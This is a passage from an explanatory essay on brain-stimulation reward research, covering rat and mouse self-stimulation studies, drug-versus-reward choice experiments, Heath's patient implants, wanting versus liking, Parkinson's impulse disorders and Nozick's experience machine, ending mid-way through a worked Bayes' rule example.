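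For their 1954 paper, Olds and Milner tested 15 rats with electrodes in different parts of the brain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, an article by a neuroscience writing group, the current was on for three hours of each session and off for 30 minutes. The score was the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed the lever at least once, so a rat could score 100 per cent with only two presses a minute. The scores in the table come from SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of revision notes for British school pupils.

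| Electrode site | Rats | Score, current on | Score, current off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septal area | 4 | 75–92% | 6–21% |
| Mammillothalamic tract | 1 | 71% | 9% |
| Cingulate cortex | 2 | 36–37% | 9–10% |
| Hippocampus | 1 | 11% | 14% |
| Corpus callosum | 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Caudate | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| Medial lemniscus | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Medial geniculate | 2 | 0% | 21–31% |
| Tegmentum | 2 | 2–77% | 1–81% |

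Most of the evidence for reward comes from the four rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region just above the hypothalamus. Current had the opposite effect on the two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate, which pressed the lever only when it delivered no current. Current at several other sites made little difference.

*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports on 76 electrodes placed roughly at random in the middle and front of the brain. Rats sought stimulation at 36 of these sites, avoided it at 11, and showed neither reaction at the other 29. The pedal lay below the only opening in the box, so even without current a rat pressed it about 25 times in the first hour. After that, it pressed at most about five times an hour. With current, the rate varied from about 200 presses an hour at the front of the brain to about 5,000 in the rear of the hypothalamus. In one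 part of the midbrain it reached 7,000, or almost two presses a second.

These rates don't directly measure the strength of the reward. Olds suggested that they depended on how many reward cells surrounded the electrode's tip. In one part of the septal area, a current of 10 microamperes produced the same rate as one of 150, presumably because the additional cells that the stronger current reached were neutral. He therefore used other tests too, including one in which a rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever and then had to cross an electrified grid to reach another. Well-fed rats endured much more painful shocks for brain stimulation than rats that hadn't eaten for a day endured for food. Olds judged that in some cases the drive for stimulation was at least twice as strong as this hunger.

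He also tested whether the current merely forced the rat's limbs to move. Hungry rats learned a maze for stimulation almost as fast as others learned it for food. Their average time on the first run of the day, before they had received any current that day, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 on the fourth. They evidently remembered where the stimulation was and went to get it.

It is less clear whether the current imitates a particular natural reward. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) describes electrodes that made rats eat when the experimenter turned them on. All the rats that ate also stimulated themselves at high rates, and hunger often raised those rates. But Thompson describes a later study in which Olds and two colleagues used much finer electrodes and found some sites that produced only eating, others that produced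 only drinking, and a wide band that produced only self-stimulation. The reward system seems partly separate from the systems for particular needs, which could explain why meeting one need doesn't always stop an animal from pressing.

Brain stimulation also reinforces behaviour in monkeys, as Bursten and Delgado reported in *Positive reinforcement induced by intracerebral stimulation in the monkey* (1958). Doctors have tried it in human patients, who can describe what it feels like.

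### Whether rats starve themselves

A French teaching text from ENS Lyon gives the popular version of the story. A rat with an electrode in its septal area discovers that it can stimulate itself with a lever, does so without stopping and no longer takes time to eat. The text credits the discovery to Olds and Milner and says exactly the same thing happens with drugs.

The 1954 experiment can't support this. SimpleStudy notes that the rats spent only a few hours a day in the test box and ate normally outside it. The electrodes were also in the septal area, where pressing slowed when rats had more time. Olds found that one rat with a septal electrode pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had one hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had 24 hours. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus did not slow down in this way. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and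 then resumed at the same rate.

In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave hungry rats one hour a day to press a lever for food, their only chance to eat. When a second lever offered brain stimulation during the same hour, rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent the time on that lever and ate too little to stay alive. Rats with septal electrodes kept pressing for food.

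Popular accounts leave out the one-hour limit, which changes what the experiment means. A rat that spends the hour at the stimulation lever must go hungry for the next 23, even if it would gladly have eaten an hour later. To avoid this, it would have to give up an effect that came within a second of each press to prevent a hunger it didn't yet feel. Its behaviour resembles the temporary preferences that Ainslie describes. The result is still striking, because the rats faced the same choice every day and didn't learn to eat first.

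In 1964 Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer reported that rats with round-the-clock access to both stimulation and food pressed heavily at first but then settled into a routine that included eating and sleeping. Together, the two experiments suggest that rats can choose stimulation in the right part of the brain over food when they have only a short time for both, and that giving them more time removes much of the conflict.

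*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* claims to refute the belief that stimulation overrides the need to eat. Its rats received continuous stimulation for up to six weeks through electrodes on both sides of the brain in the medial forebrain bundle, the tract where Olds got some of his most reliable results. They lost weight at first, but the loss stopped within one to three weeks, and they then gained weight with the current still on. This is good evidence that the current itself doesn't destroy appetite. But the rats didn't have to press for it, so they never had to choose between stimulation and a meal, and the study can't refute a claim about that choice.

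### Switching on dopamine neurons with light

An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, along with nerve fibres passing through, so Olds couldn't tell which cells produced the reward. Optogenetics makes this easier to study. Researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and implant an optic fibre above them. A pulse of light then makes those neurons fire, and the experimenter can let the animal control the light.

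Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013), in *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, let mice press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons with light, in a midbrain region involved in movement and learning. The mice readily learned to press the lever without any food or other natural reward. Mice lose interest in food as they fill up, but their pressing for light did not decline in this way. When the number of presses required for each pulse of light changed, the mice adjusted how fast they pressed, so they weren't just repeating a fixed movement.

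Ilango, Kesner and colleagues (2014), in *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, found that mice quickly learned to press a lever for light that stimulated a neighbouring group of dopamine neurons. Soon after the light stopped working, the mice pressed much less, as Olds's first lever rat had. A habit that fades this quickly differs from addiction, in which people keep looking for a drug even when it is hard to get or harms them.

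Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues at the University of Geneva tested the second of these conditions in 2015. All their mice learned to press a lever that switched on their own dopamine neurons with light, and after weeks without access, a cue could make them start pressing again. When the researchers added a mild foot shock, some mice stopped and others carried on. In the group's later work, roughly 60 per cent of mice carried on for light and roughly 20 per cent for cocaine. This may be because cocaine also acts on serotonin, another chemical messenger, which seems to make compulsive use less likely.

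*Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock* describes a similar procedure. Mice poked their noses into a hole to get pulses of light. For an hour a day over three days, every third pulse came with a half-second shock to the feet. A computer program then divided the mice into those that persevered and those that gave up, based on how often they poked and how much light they obtained. Before the shocks, the two groups had been willing to do about the same amount of work for a pulse, so a mouse's willingness to work for stimulation didn't predict whether it would put up with pain for it.

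Drugs produce the same division. In Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues' *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum* (2022), mice took cocaine through a tube into a vein, and only a fraction continued when they risked a shock. Those that continued had stronger connections onto cells in the dorsal striatum, a region involved in habits and the choice of actions. In an experiment published in 2018, the Geneva group altered the connections to this region from the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to assess rewards. Strengthening them made mice that had stopped pressing for light press again despite the shocks, and weakening them had the opposite effect.

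These experiments are the best animal evidence that reward signals can be hijacked. They show that stimulating dopamine neurons, with no drug or natural reward, is enough to make some animals keep seeking the stimulation despite electric shocks. The proportion of mice that persisted is less informative, because it depends on the strength and frequency of the shocks and on where the researchers set the cutoff between persisting and giving up. The mice that gave up had also learned to want the stimulation, but they stopped seeking it when it began to hurt.

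### Cocaine against sweetened water

In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise reported that 90 per cent of rats with unlimited access to intravenous cocaine died within 30 days, compared with 36 per cent of rats with unlimited heroin. Each cage had food and one lever that delivered the drug, but nothing else that a rat would work for.

Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007), in *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, let rats choose between two levers. One delivered a dose of cocaine into a vein, and the other gave 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. The rats had free access to food and plain water in their home cages, so they needed neither reward. Each day, a rat first tried each lever separately, twice, to learn what it delivered. It then made eight choices, ten minutes apart, and choosing one lever withdrew the other.

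Of these rats, 94 per cent preferred saccharin. The preference appeared on the second day and developed as quickly as it did in rats whose cocaine lever delivered nothing. The rats still chose cocaine about 16 per cent of the time on average. Cocaine did have some value to rats, because others came to prefer it when the alternative was an inactive lever or plain water.

Lenoir and colleagues then tried to reverse the result:

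- **Dose.** They raised each dose of cocaine from 0.25 to 1.5 milligrams, half the amount that causes convulsions. The preference for saccharin stayed the same.
- **Delay.** Cocaine takes about six seconds to act, so they delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds. The rats chose it slightly less often but still preferred it.
- **Price.** When both rewards cost eight presses instead of two, the preference for saccharin grew.
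- **Drug history.** Eleven rats had taken cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake had risen from about 7 to 26 milligrams. None of them preferred cocaine once saccharin was available.

Of another 24 rats that had learned to prefer the cocaine lever when the other lever did nothing, 22 abandoned that preference.

The result is hard to reconcile with theories that rank rewards by how much dopamine they release. Lenoir and colleagues reviewed earlier measurements and found that cocaine raised dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region central to reward learning, far more than sugar or saccharin did, so rats choosing by dopamine alone would have chosen cocaine. The receptors may adapt to so much dopamine, or sweetness may act through the brain's own opioids. Cocaine also activates stress pathways, which could make it less attractive, although the rats with a long drug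 history no longer hesitated to press for it.

The experiment shows that rats don't automatically prefer a drug that acts directly on the reward system to a signal from the tongue. Saccharin is artificial, so the result doesn't show that natural rewards beat artificial ones. The rats gave up one reward signal that brought no benefit for another. A 4 per cent solution of ordinary sugar had much the same effect.

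In 2010 the same laboratory measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* describes an experiment in which the work required to get sweet water rose in steps, to as much as 16 times that required for cocaine, until the rats chose the two equally often. Most rats valued cocaine about as much as faintly sweet water. A minority, fewer than 15 per cent even among the rats with the heaviest past use, kept choosing cocaine, and some did so when they were hungry and could choose real sugar instead. This minority matters for the hijack account because an average across all the rats would have hidden it.

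Other methods give different rankings. The review *Sugar addiction* concludes that rodents seem less motivated to obtain sugar than cocaine or heroin, based partly on experiments that measure how hard they will work for one reward at a time. An animal may work very hard for a drug when nothing else is available, yet choose an alternative when one is offered. Many laboratories have tested only one reward at a time.

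Experiments with monkeys also suggest the opposite. Lenoir and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which most monkeys preferred high doses of cocaine to dry food, even while they lost a dangerous amount of weight. The food in most of these studies was barely sweet, and in some it took ten times as much effort to get as the drug. But in one study every monkey preferred the highest dose of cocaine to a gram of sugar when both took the same effort. The sugar may have been too little or too dry, or primates may be more susceptible to cocaine than rats are, in which case the results from rats would underestimate the danger to people.

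### Company and Rat Park

Social contact can also compete with a drug as a reward. In a 2018 study, Marco Venniro, Yavin Shaham and colleagues trained rats to press one lever for methamphetamine or heroin and another to open a door to a second rat. When the rats had to choose, they chose company almost every time, regardless of their sex, the dose or how long they had gone without the drug. Even rats that scored high on a scale modelled on the human diagnosis of addiction chose company. Rats took more of the drug when the researchers delayed the meeting or gave them a shock for choosing it.

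The group later obtained similar results with cocaine. According to the summary in *What does a dollar mean to you?*, an article on paying patients to stay off drugs, all the rats chose company every time unless company was delayed or came with punishment. The effect of delay matters outside the laboratory because a drug works within seconds, while most of the things that compete with it in a person's life take much longer.

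Zernig, Kummer and Prast (2013), in *Dyadic Social Interaction as an Alternative Reward to Cocaine*, tested rats' preferences without levers. They let each rat meet another rat in one compartment, gave it cocaine in a different one, and later recorded where it spent its time. Four 15-minute meetings were enough to shift rats that had preferred the cocaine compartment towards the social one. The researchers paired animals of the same sex and similar weight so that neither mating nor rank would explain the result.

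There is some evidence that company and brain stimulation use the same cells. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* identified the neurons that became active when a rat met young rats. Rats then worked to have those neurons activated artificially, with no other rat present. This is close to wireheading with a social reward, and it suggests that exciting the right cells can imitate even a complex reward.

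Company can increase drug use as well as reduce it. According to the review *Is It Possible to Shift from Down to Top Rank?*, rats housed in pairs take more cocaine if both can get it, and less if only one can. Rats also prefer companions who share their history with the drug. In the experiments where rats chose company over the drug, they had to give up a dose to get it. When rats get company and the drug at the same time, each can make the other more attractive.

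The best-known experiment on how an animal's surroundings affect its drug use is Rat Park. In the late 1970s the psychologist Bruce Alexander and colleagues at Simon Fraser University built a plywood enclosure with about 200 times the floor area of a standard cage. It housed 16 to 20 rats of both sexes, with objects to explore and space to raise young. Alexander compared them with rats kept alone in small cages. Both groups could drink plain water or a morphine solution sweetened to hide its bitter taste. The caged rats drank more morphine, about 19 times as much in one condition. Most rats that had been given only morphine solution to drink for 57 days before entering Rat Park also chose plain water when they could.

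Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. In 1989, Bozarth, Aileen Murray and Wise tested intravenous drugs. Isolated rats took somewhat more heroin than rats living in groups, but the grouped rats took it too, and housing had little effect on how much cocaine the rats took. In 1996, Bruce Petrie found no comparable effect of housing on how much morphine rats drank, and suggested that the strain of rat might have changed since the original work. But in 2008, Marcello Solinas and colleagues reported that a month in larger cages with toys and running wheels removed several lasting effects of cocaine in mice.

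The broader literature supports a weaker version of Alexander's claim. The review *Dopamine Circuit Mechanisms of Addiction-Like Behaviors* finds that isolation, poor parental care and defeat by other animals generally, though not always, increase how much amphetamine, cocaine, alcohol or heroin an animal later takes. Rewarding social contact can protect even rats with long experience of a drug.

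Rat Park can't show which part of the surroundings made the difference, because its rats had mates as well as more space, more company and more to do. Drinking is also a poor measure of addiction. A rat may avoid a solution because it tastes bad, or because morphine makes it too sluggish to climb, fight and mate. Alexander favoured an explanation like the second, in which the drug interferes with things the rat would rather do. On that view, the isolated rats drank more partly because they had few other activities for the drug to interfere with.

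A cage with one lever has the same defect in a more extreme form, because it leaves out most of what a rat would normally give up. It can show that a current or a drug is rewarding, and how much pain or work the rat will accept for it. But the original claim is that people sacrifice a great deal to seek out such signals. People can usually get food and company, though often after a delay, and some have very little of either. We have to study people to learn how many are like the rats that chose saccharin and how many are like the few that kept taking cocaine.

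## Patients and self-reports: whether the reward signal measures happiness

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, began implanting electrodes in patients' brains in 1950, three years before Olds stimulated his first rat. His patients could describe what the current felt like. Some spoke of pleasure, but others kept pressing a button to receive current that left them frustrated or anxious. If people will work for a signal they don't enjoy, how hard they work doesn't measure how happy it makes them.

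### Heath's experiments

Most of Heath's patients came from the back wards of state mental hospitals. The best known, whom he called B-19, was a 24-year-old gay man with epilepsy and a history of depression and drug use. Police were holding him for possession of marijuana when he agreed to take part. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, Heath placed electrodes in several regions of B-19's brain and, for limited periods, let him stimulate those regions himself with a push-button device.

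B-19 soon concentrated on stimulating the septal area, where Olds and Milner had their best results with rats. He pressed 1,200 times in one three-hour session, and 1,500 and 900 times on other occasions. The first session averaged 400 presses an hour, far slower than Olds's fastest rats. B-19 protested whenever Heath took the device away. He reported pleasure, alertness, goodwill and sexual arousal. In *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, Moan and Heath (1972) add euphoria, relaxation and confidence, based partly on his statements and partly on his behavior.

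Heath wanted to find out whether the current could make B-19 heterosexual. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual then listed homosexuality as a "sexual deviation". Heath showed B-19 a pornographic film of heterosexual sex, and later paid a woman $50 to have sex with him in a curtained room, with wires running from B-19's head to recording equipment next door. Heath stimulated B-19's septal area and declared the experiment a success. He claimed that B-19 later had a ten-month affair with a married woman, although a later review of Heath's work casts doubt on this.

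Heath abused his position. B-19 was in police custody and suicidally depressed, so he could hardly give free consent, and the sexual experiment treated no illness. His situation also weakens the evidence, because he depended on Heath for access to the button and could easily tell what Heath hoped to hear. Elliot Valenstein, who had studied brain stimulation in rats, accused Heath of working without proper controls and reading what he wanted into his data.

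Heath's laboratory had treated patients as experimental animals before. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"*, an article on the ethics of brain stimulation, treats an experiment the laboratory published in 1963 as a clear case of mind control. A 35-year-old man had electrodes in eight brain structures, which the researchers labelled "rewarding" or "aversive". They gave him a lever and a button and varied which electrode each one switched on, following a procedure earlier researchers had used to control the behaviour of animals.

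Another patient's experience makes it harder to call the septal electrode a pleasure button. *Physical Control of the Mind*, a 1969 book by the brain-implant researcher José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes sudden sleep. He carried a stimulator for 17 weeks, and a counter showed that he used the septal button more than any other. It made him feel "good", as if he were approaching orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The button also relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him another reason to press it.

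A patient with epilepsy most often chose to stimulate a site in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, although the current there irritated him. He explained that it almost brought back a memory, which he was trying to recall. Heath concluded in *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) that patients will stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

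### A woman who could not leave the dial alone

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus. Surgeons had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she soon noticed that it also produced erotic sensations. She kept the current at 75 per cent of its maximum and often added short bursts at full strength. These aroused her but did not bring her to orgasm, and she continued even though she had several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), a post on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, reproduces the clinical description.

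At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. The finger she used to turn the dial developed a chronic ulcer. She tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but soon demanded it back each time. Over two years she developed anxiety attacks, feelings of detachment from herself and bouts of excessive water drinking, and became almost completely inactive.

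Her behaviour is closer than B-19's to the popular story of the rat that neglects everything for a lever. She had food and a family available all day, so the one-hour limit that explains much of Routtenberg and Lindy's result doesn't apply to her. Her requests to have the device taken away fit Ainslie's idea of a temporary preference. But nothing in the clinical description suggests that the stimulation made her happy.

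Portenoy and colleagues concluded that the case establishes the potential for addiction to deep brain stimulation, in which an implanted electrode delivers current to the brain. One case can't show how often this happens, because doctors publish the unusual cases. Surgeons have since implanted stimulators in well over 100,000 people, mostly for movement disorders, and reports of compulsive use have remained rare. Mind Hacks mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of a "morphine like" sensation he got by switching his stimulator on and off. The small number of reports is only weakly reassuring, because surgeons usually choose electrode sites for reasons other than reward and many patients can't adjust the current freely. The woman's case also can't identify a particular reward circuit, because Portenoy and colleagues' brain scans showed that the current raised energy use in both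 hemispheres.

### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine produced pleasure, and many researchers held it for years afterwards. The psychologist Kent Berridge believed it too, until his own experiments contradicted it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how this happened.

The experiments used facial reactions to measure pleasure. Babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. Apes, monkeys and rats make similar faces, so an experimenter can put a drop of solution in a rat's mouth and count its reactions. Drugs that block dopamine didn't reduce the lip-licking, as they should have if dopamine caused pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues then used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain where reward depends on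 it most. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of it never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as normal when the experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths.

To test whether the toxin had left only a fixed reflex in place, the experimenters trained the rats to dislike a sweet taste, and the rats began to gape at it. A drug that makes food tastier without acting on dopamine increased their positive reactions to another taste. The rats could still change how much they liked a taste, even though they wouldn't cross the cage to get food.

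Experiments in the other direction gave a matching result. In 1991, Berridge and Valenstein stimulated rats' brains with electrodes that made them eat, and watched their faces as they tasted sugar. The rats ate more but showed no more signs of enjoying the taste, and some signs of disgust increased.

Berridge puts "wanting" in quotation marks when he means the pull that dopamine drives, because this pull can differ from what a person thinks is worth having. Both rewards and the cues that predict them can trigger it. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, attribute wanting to a large, widespread brain system and liking to a smaller set of "hotspots". Researchers find these hotspots by injecting a tiny amount of a drug, such as one that acts on opioid receptors, into a rat's brain and checking whether the rat then reacts more positively to sugar (*Hedonic hotspot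 in rat olfactory tubercle*, 2026). So far they have found hotspots in several brain structures, and each hotspot fills only part of its structure.

Experiments on people support the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still rate the pleasantness of milkshakes normally, even when they are apathetic about getting them. *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism* (Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger, 2018) reports an experiment in which volunteers took a drug that blocks opioid receptors. The drug reduced their pleasure in erotic pictures and had less effect on their response to symbols of money. It also reduced activity in several reward regions when the picture appeared, but not while they waited for it.

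The separation between dopamine and pleasure is less certain in people than in rats. In 2019 Laura Ferreri and colleagues reported that volunteers enjoyed music more after taking a drug that raises dopamine and less after taking one that blocks it. Much of the pleasure of music may come from anticipating what comes next, or dopamine may contribute to some pleasures and not to others.

Facial reactions are limited evidence of feeling too. Rats whose forebrain has been disconnected from the lower brain still react to sweet and bitter tastes, so lip-licking doesn't prove that a rat feels anything. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, accepts that nobody can be certain what an animal feels. He treats "liking" as an objective process that may or may not be conscious, and argues that verbal reports are also imperfect evidence, because people often explain their own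 behaviour wrongly.

In one experiment he cites, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They insisted that both were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Their self-reports alone would not have revealed that they wanted the cocaine.

In 1993, Robinson and Berridge built a theory of addiction on the distinction between wanting and liking. Repeated drug use makes some people's wanting system more reactive to the drug and its cues, and this change can last for years. They then want the drug more, but may like it less or just as much as before. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time but liked it about as much as before.

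In the most extreme demonstration, researchers made rats seek out an electrified rod that normal rats avoid after one or two shocks. Whenever a rat was close to the rod, they used light to stimulate cells in its amygdala, which helps assign emotional importance to things. These rats returned to the rod, touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks still hurt. This shows that an animal can pursue something that gives it no pleasure. It doesn't show that addicted people are usually in that state, and Robinson and Berridge suggest it would apply to only a few extreme cases.

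### B-19 reconsidered

Calling an electrode a "pleasure button" conflates three effects its current might have. It might strengthen the habit of pressing, make the person want to press again, or feel good. In *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2008) separate reward into these components, which they call learning, wanting and liking. They also question whether the famous human electrodes produced much pleasure.

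Heath's reports are consistent with their doubt. B-19 pressed the button hundreds of times an hour without seeming to have had enough. The current aroused him and increased his interest in the hospital's female staff and a pornographic film, among other things. His reported orgasms came during masturbation or sex, apparently never from the button alone. The man with narcolepsy and the woman with the thalamic electrode both felt that they were approaching something that never arrived. All this is what one would expect if the current increased desire more than enjoyment.

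It is still only a reinterpretation, made decades later, of notes by a researcher with a strong interest in the result. B-19 did report pleasure, but nobody can now ask him whether he meant that the current itself felt good or that it was exciting to feel that something good was about to happen. Both could have been true. We can't infer from the notes how much pleasure he felt by counting his presses, because any of the three processes above can make a person press more.

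### When the drug comes from a neurologist

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, to help them move more easily. Some develop strong new urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex, which doctors call impulse-control disorders. Researchers can use these cases to test what dopamine does in people who weren't looking for a pleasurable drug.

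Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published the largest early study in 2010. It covered 3,090 patients at specialist clinics in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, the researchers randomly selected patients from those with scheduled visits and interviewed them about four kinds of behaviour. The rates in the table come from MDedge's report on the first presentation of the results at a medical congress.

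| Current disorder | Taking a dopamine agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The patients in the right-hand column were generally taking dopamine drugs too, because most people with Parkinson's take levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. The comparison is therefore between more and less direct stimulation of the receptors. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study, reports impulse-control disorders in 12.7 per cent of 613 patients with Parkinson's and 1.6 per cent of 179 people without it.

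Such a survey records everyone at one moment, so the drug might not be the cause. For example, neurologists tend to prescribe agonists to younger patients, and younger people may be more inclined to gamble. But *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the same rates in Luxembourg, 15.4 per cent with agonists and 6.9 per cent without, and age at diagnosis made little difference. In the Spanish study, the risk rose with the dose. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues followed 411 patients in France and found that the disorders tended to fade after patients stopped taking agonists. Together these results make a strong case that the drugs cause many of the disorders.

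Estimates of how common impulse control disorders are depend on what a study counts. The Hospitalist's *Neurologists may miss the boat on impulse control disorders* reports that about 45 per cent of the patients Corvol's group studied developed a disorder over five years. Weintraub's figure of 17 per cent is much lower, partly because it includes only current disorders. *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder*, a Brazilian study from 2026, found symptoms in 42 of 90 patients, but it used a screening questionnaire, which also picks up people whose symptoms fall short of a disorder.

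Some patients instead develop a craving for levodopa itself. They take far more than their prescribed dose, and a few visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. Robinson and Berridge report that these patients don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. In brain scans, levodopa released more dopamine in those who said they wanted the drug more, but not in those who said they liked it more. The craving can intensify just after a dose, which is hard to explain if they take the drug only to relieve withdrawal.

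This is better evidence than Heath's that wanting can be separate from liking in people, because it comes from thousands of patients whose doctors did not want to produce the effect. But at any one time about five in six of Weintraub's patients on agonists had none of the four disorders, which limits how powerful one can claim the signal is.

### The experience machine

The patients already had a reward signal and could not always resist it. Another question is whether people would choose such a signal in advance if it did make them happy. The philosopher Robert Nozick posed the standard version of this question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

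Nozick imagined a machine that gives people any experience they want. Someone would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain, believing that they were really writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their experiences for the next two. Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought we want to do certain things and be certain kinds of people, not just to feel as if we do or are, and that we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build.

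Many philosophers took the expected refusal as an argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself for a person and only pain is bad. If the machine offers more pleasure and people still rightly refuse it, something besides pleasure and pain must affect how well a life goes.

Nozick's machine supplies the illusion of writing a novel or making a friend along with the pleasure, whereas Heath's button supplies at most a feeling and leaves the rest of the patient's life unchanged. Many psychologists think happiness takes more than pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach, in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, describe a long tradition in which it also requires a sense of meaning or engagement. Nozick's machine could provide that sense, though it would not correspond to anything outside the tank.

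In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested whether refusals show a preference for reality. He asked students to imagine they were already in the machine. A stranger tells them that their whole life so far has been a computer program, installed in their brain by mistake, and offers to disconnect them. He varied what the students learned about their real life.

| Real life outside the machine | Stay connected | Disconnect |
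|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No details | 46% | 54% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

If students cared above all about living in reality, most should have chosen to leave the machine in every version, especially the one where they would become a rich artist. De Brigard suggested that status-quo bias, the tendency to prefer a situation because one is already in it, explains many of the answers. People asked Nozick's question believe they already live in reality, so the same bias makes them refuse the machine.

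Dan Weijers continued this work in 2014. He gave people a question close to Nozick's original, and 84 per cent refused to connect to the machine. Many cited problems that the story rules out, such as the machine breaking down. Weijers then wrote a version meant to remove the bias. In it, a stranger has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and has enjoyed the machine half more. Asked which life the stranger should choose for his own sake, people split almost evenly.

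When people started in reality, 84 per cent chose it, compared with 54 per cent when they started in the machine and knew nothing about their life outside. The 30-point gap is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different surveys with different wording, and De Brigard had only about two dozen students for each version. It is still large enough to suggest that the starting point accounts for much of the refusal Nozick expected. But the bias doesn't explain everything, because it favoured staying in De Brigard's middle version, and about half the students still chose to leave for a life they knew nothing about. Some may have left because they valued reality, and others only out of curiosity.

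The method of delivery also affects people's choices. In 2018, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that most people refused the machine but were more open to a pill with similar effects, and that a large majority would take a pill that improved their overall functioning. People may therefore be objecting partly to the tank and electrodes in Nozick's machine.

These answers show what people say they would choose after reading a paragraph. They are good evidence that many people don't regard pleasant experience as the only thing worth choosing, but poor evidence of what the same people would do with a working button. Someone who calmly refuses the machine hasn't felt the current, just as Ainslie's planner hasn't yet had the first glass. Even a unanimous refusal wouldn't refute hedonism on its own, because people can refuse something that would be good for them.

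### Reward as evidence about value

In his May 2026 talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx offered an explanation of why someone would distrust a signal that guides so much of their behaviour. He begins with a puzzle. In the usual theory of reinforcement learning, reward both teaches the learner and is what the learner tries to maximise. To teach, human reward has to be something simple and inborn, like the response to sugar. But to be what people try to maximise, it has to cover everything they care about for its own sake, such as truth or their children's welfare.

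He considers two ways one thing could fill both roles. If reward is the inborn signal, then people pursue science and love only as means to more signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button. If reward is instead the achievement of a person's goals, it is hard to explain how people acquire new goals, since learning them would already require a goal.

De Font-Reaulx therefore distinguishes the reward signal from what the mind tries to maximise, which he calls basic value. He treats the signal as evidence about basic value. The brain uses the image on the retina in a similar way, to estimate how far away an object is rather than to learn about the image itself.

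In his mathematical version, a hidden parameter θ fixes the basic value u of each step. The learner never observes θ. It receives a signal o, and can use it in the ordinary prediction-error rule in place of the reward. It still learns the right values, under standard technical conditions, if the signal is correct on average:

𝔼[o | s, a, s′] = u(s, a, s′; θ)

Here a is the action that leads from the old situation s to the new one s′. If θ stands for healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar, the condition fails, and more experience won't correct the error.

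On this view a manufactured reward is like an optical illusion, and a person who knows its source can discount it. Suppose you talk to a stranger and feel a warm glow. Before the conversation you thought it equally likely that the stranger would or wouldn't make a good friend. You feel this glow with probability 0.8 with people who would, and 0.2 with people who wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the chance that the stranger would make a good friend is now

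(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

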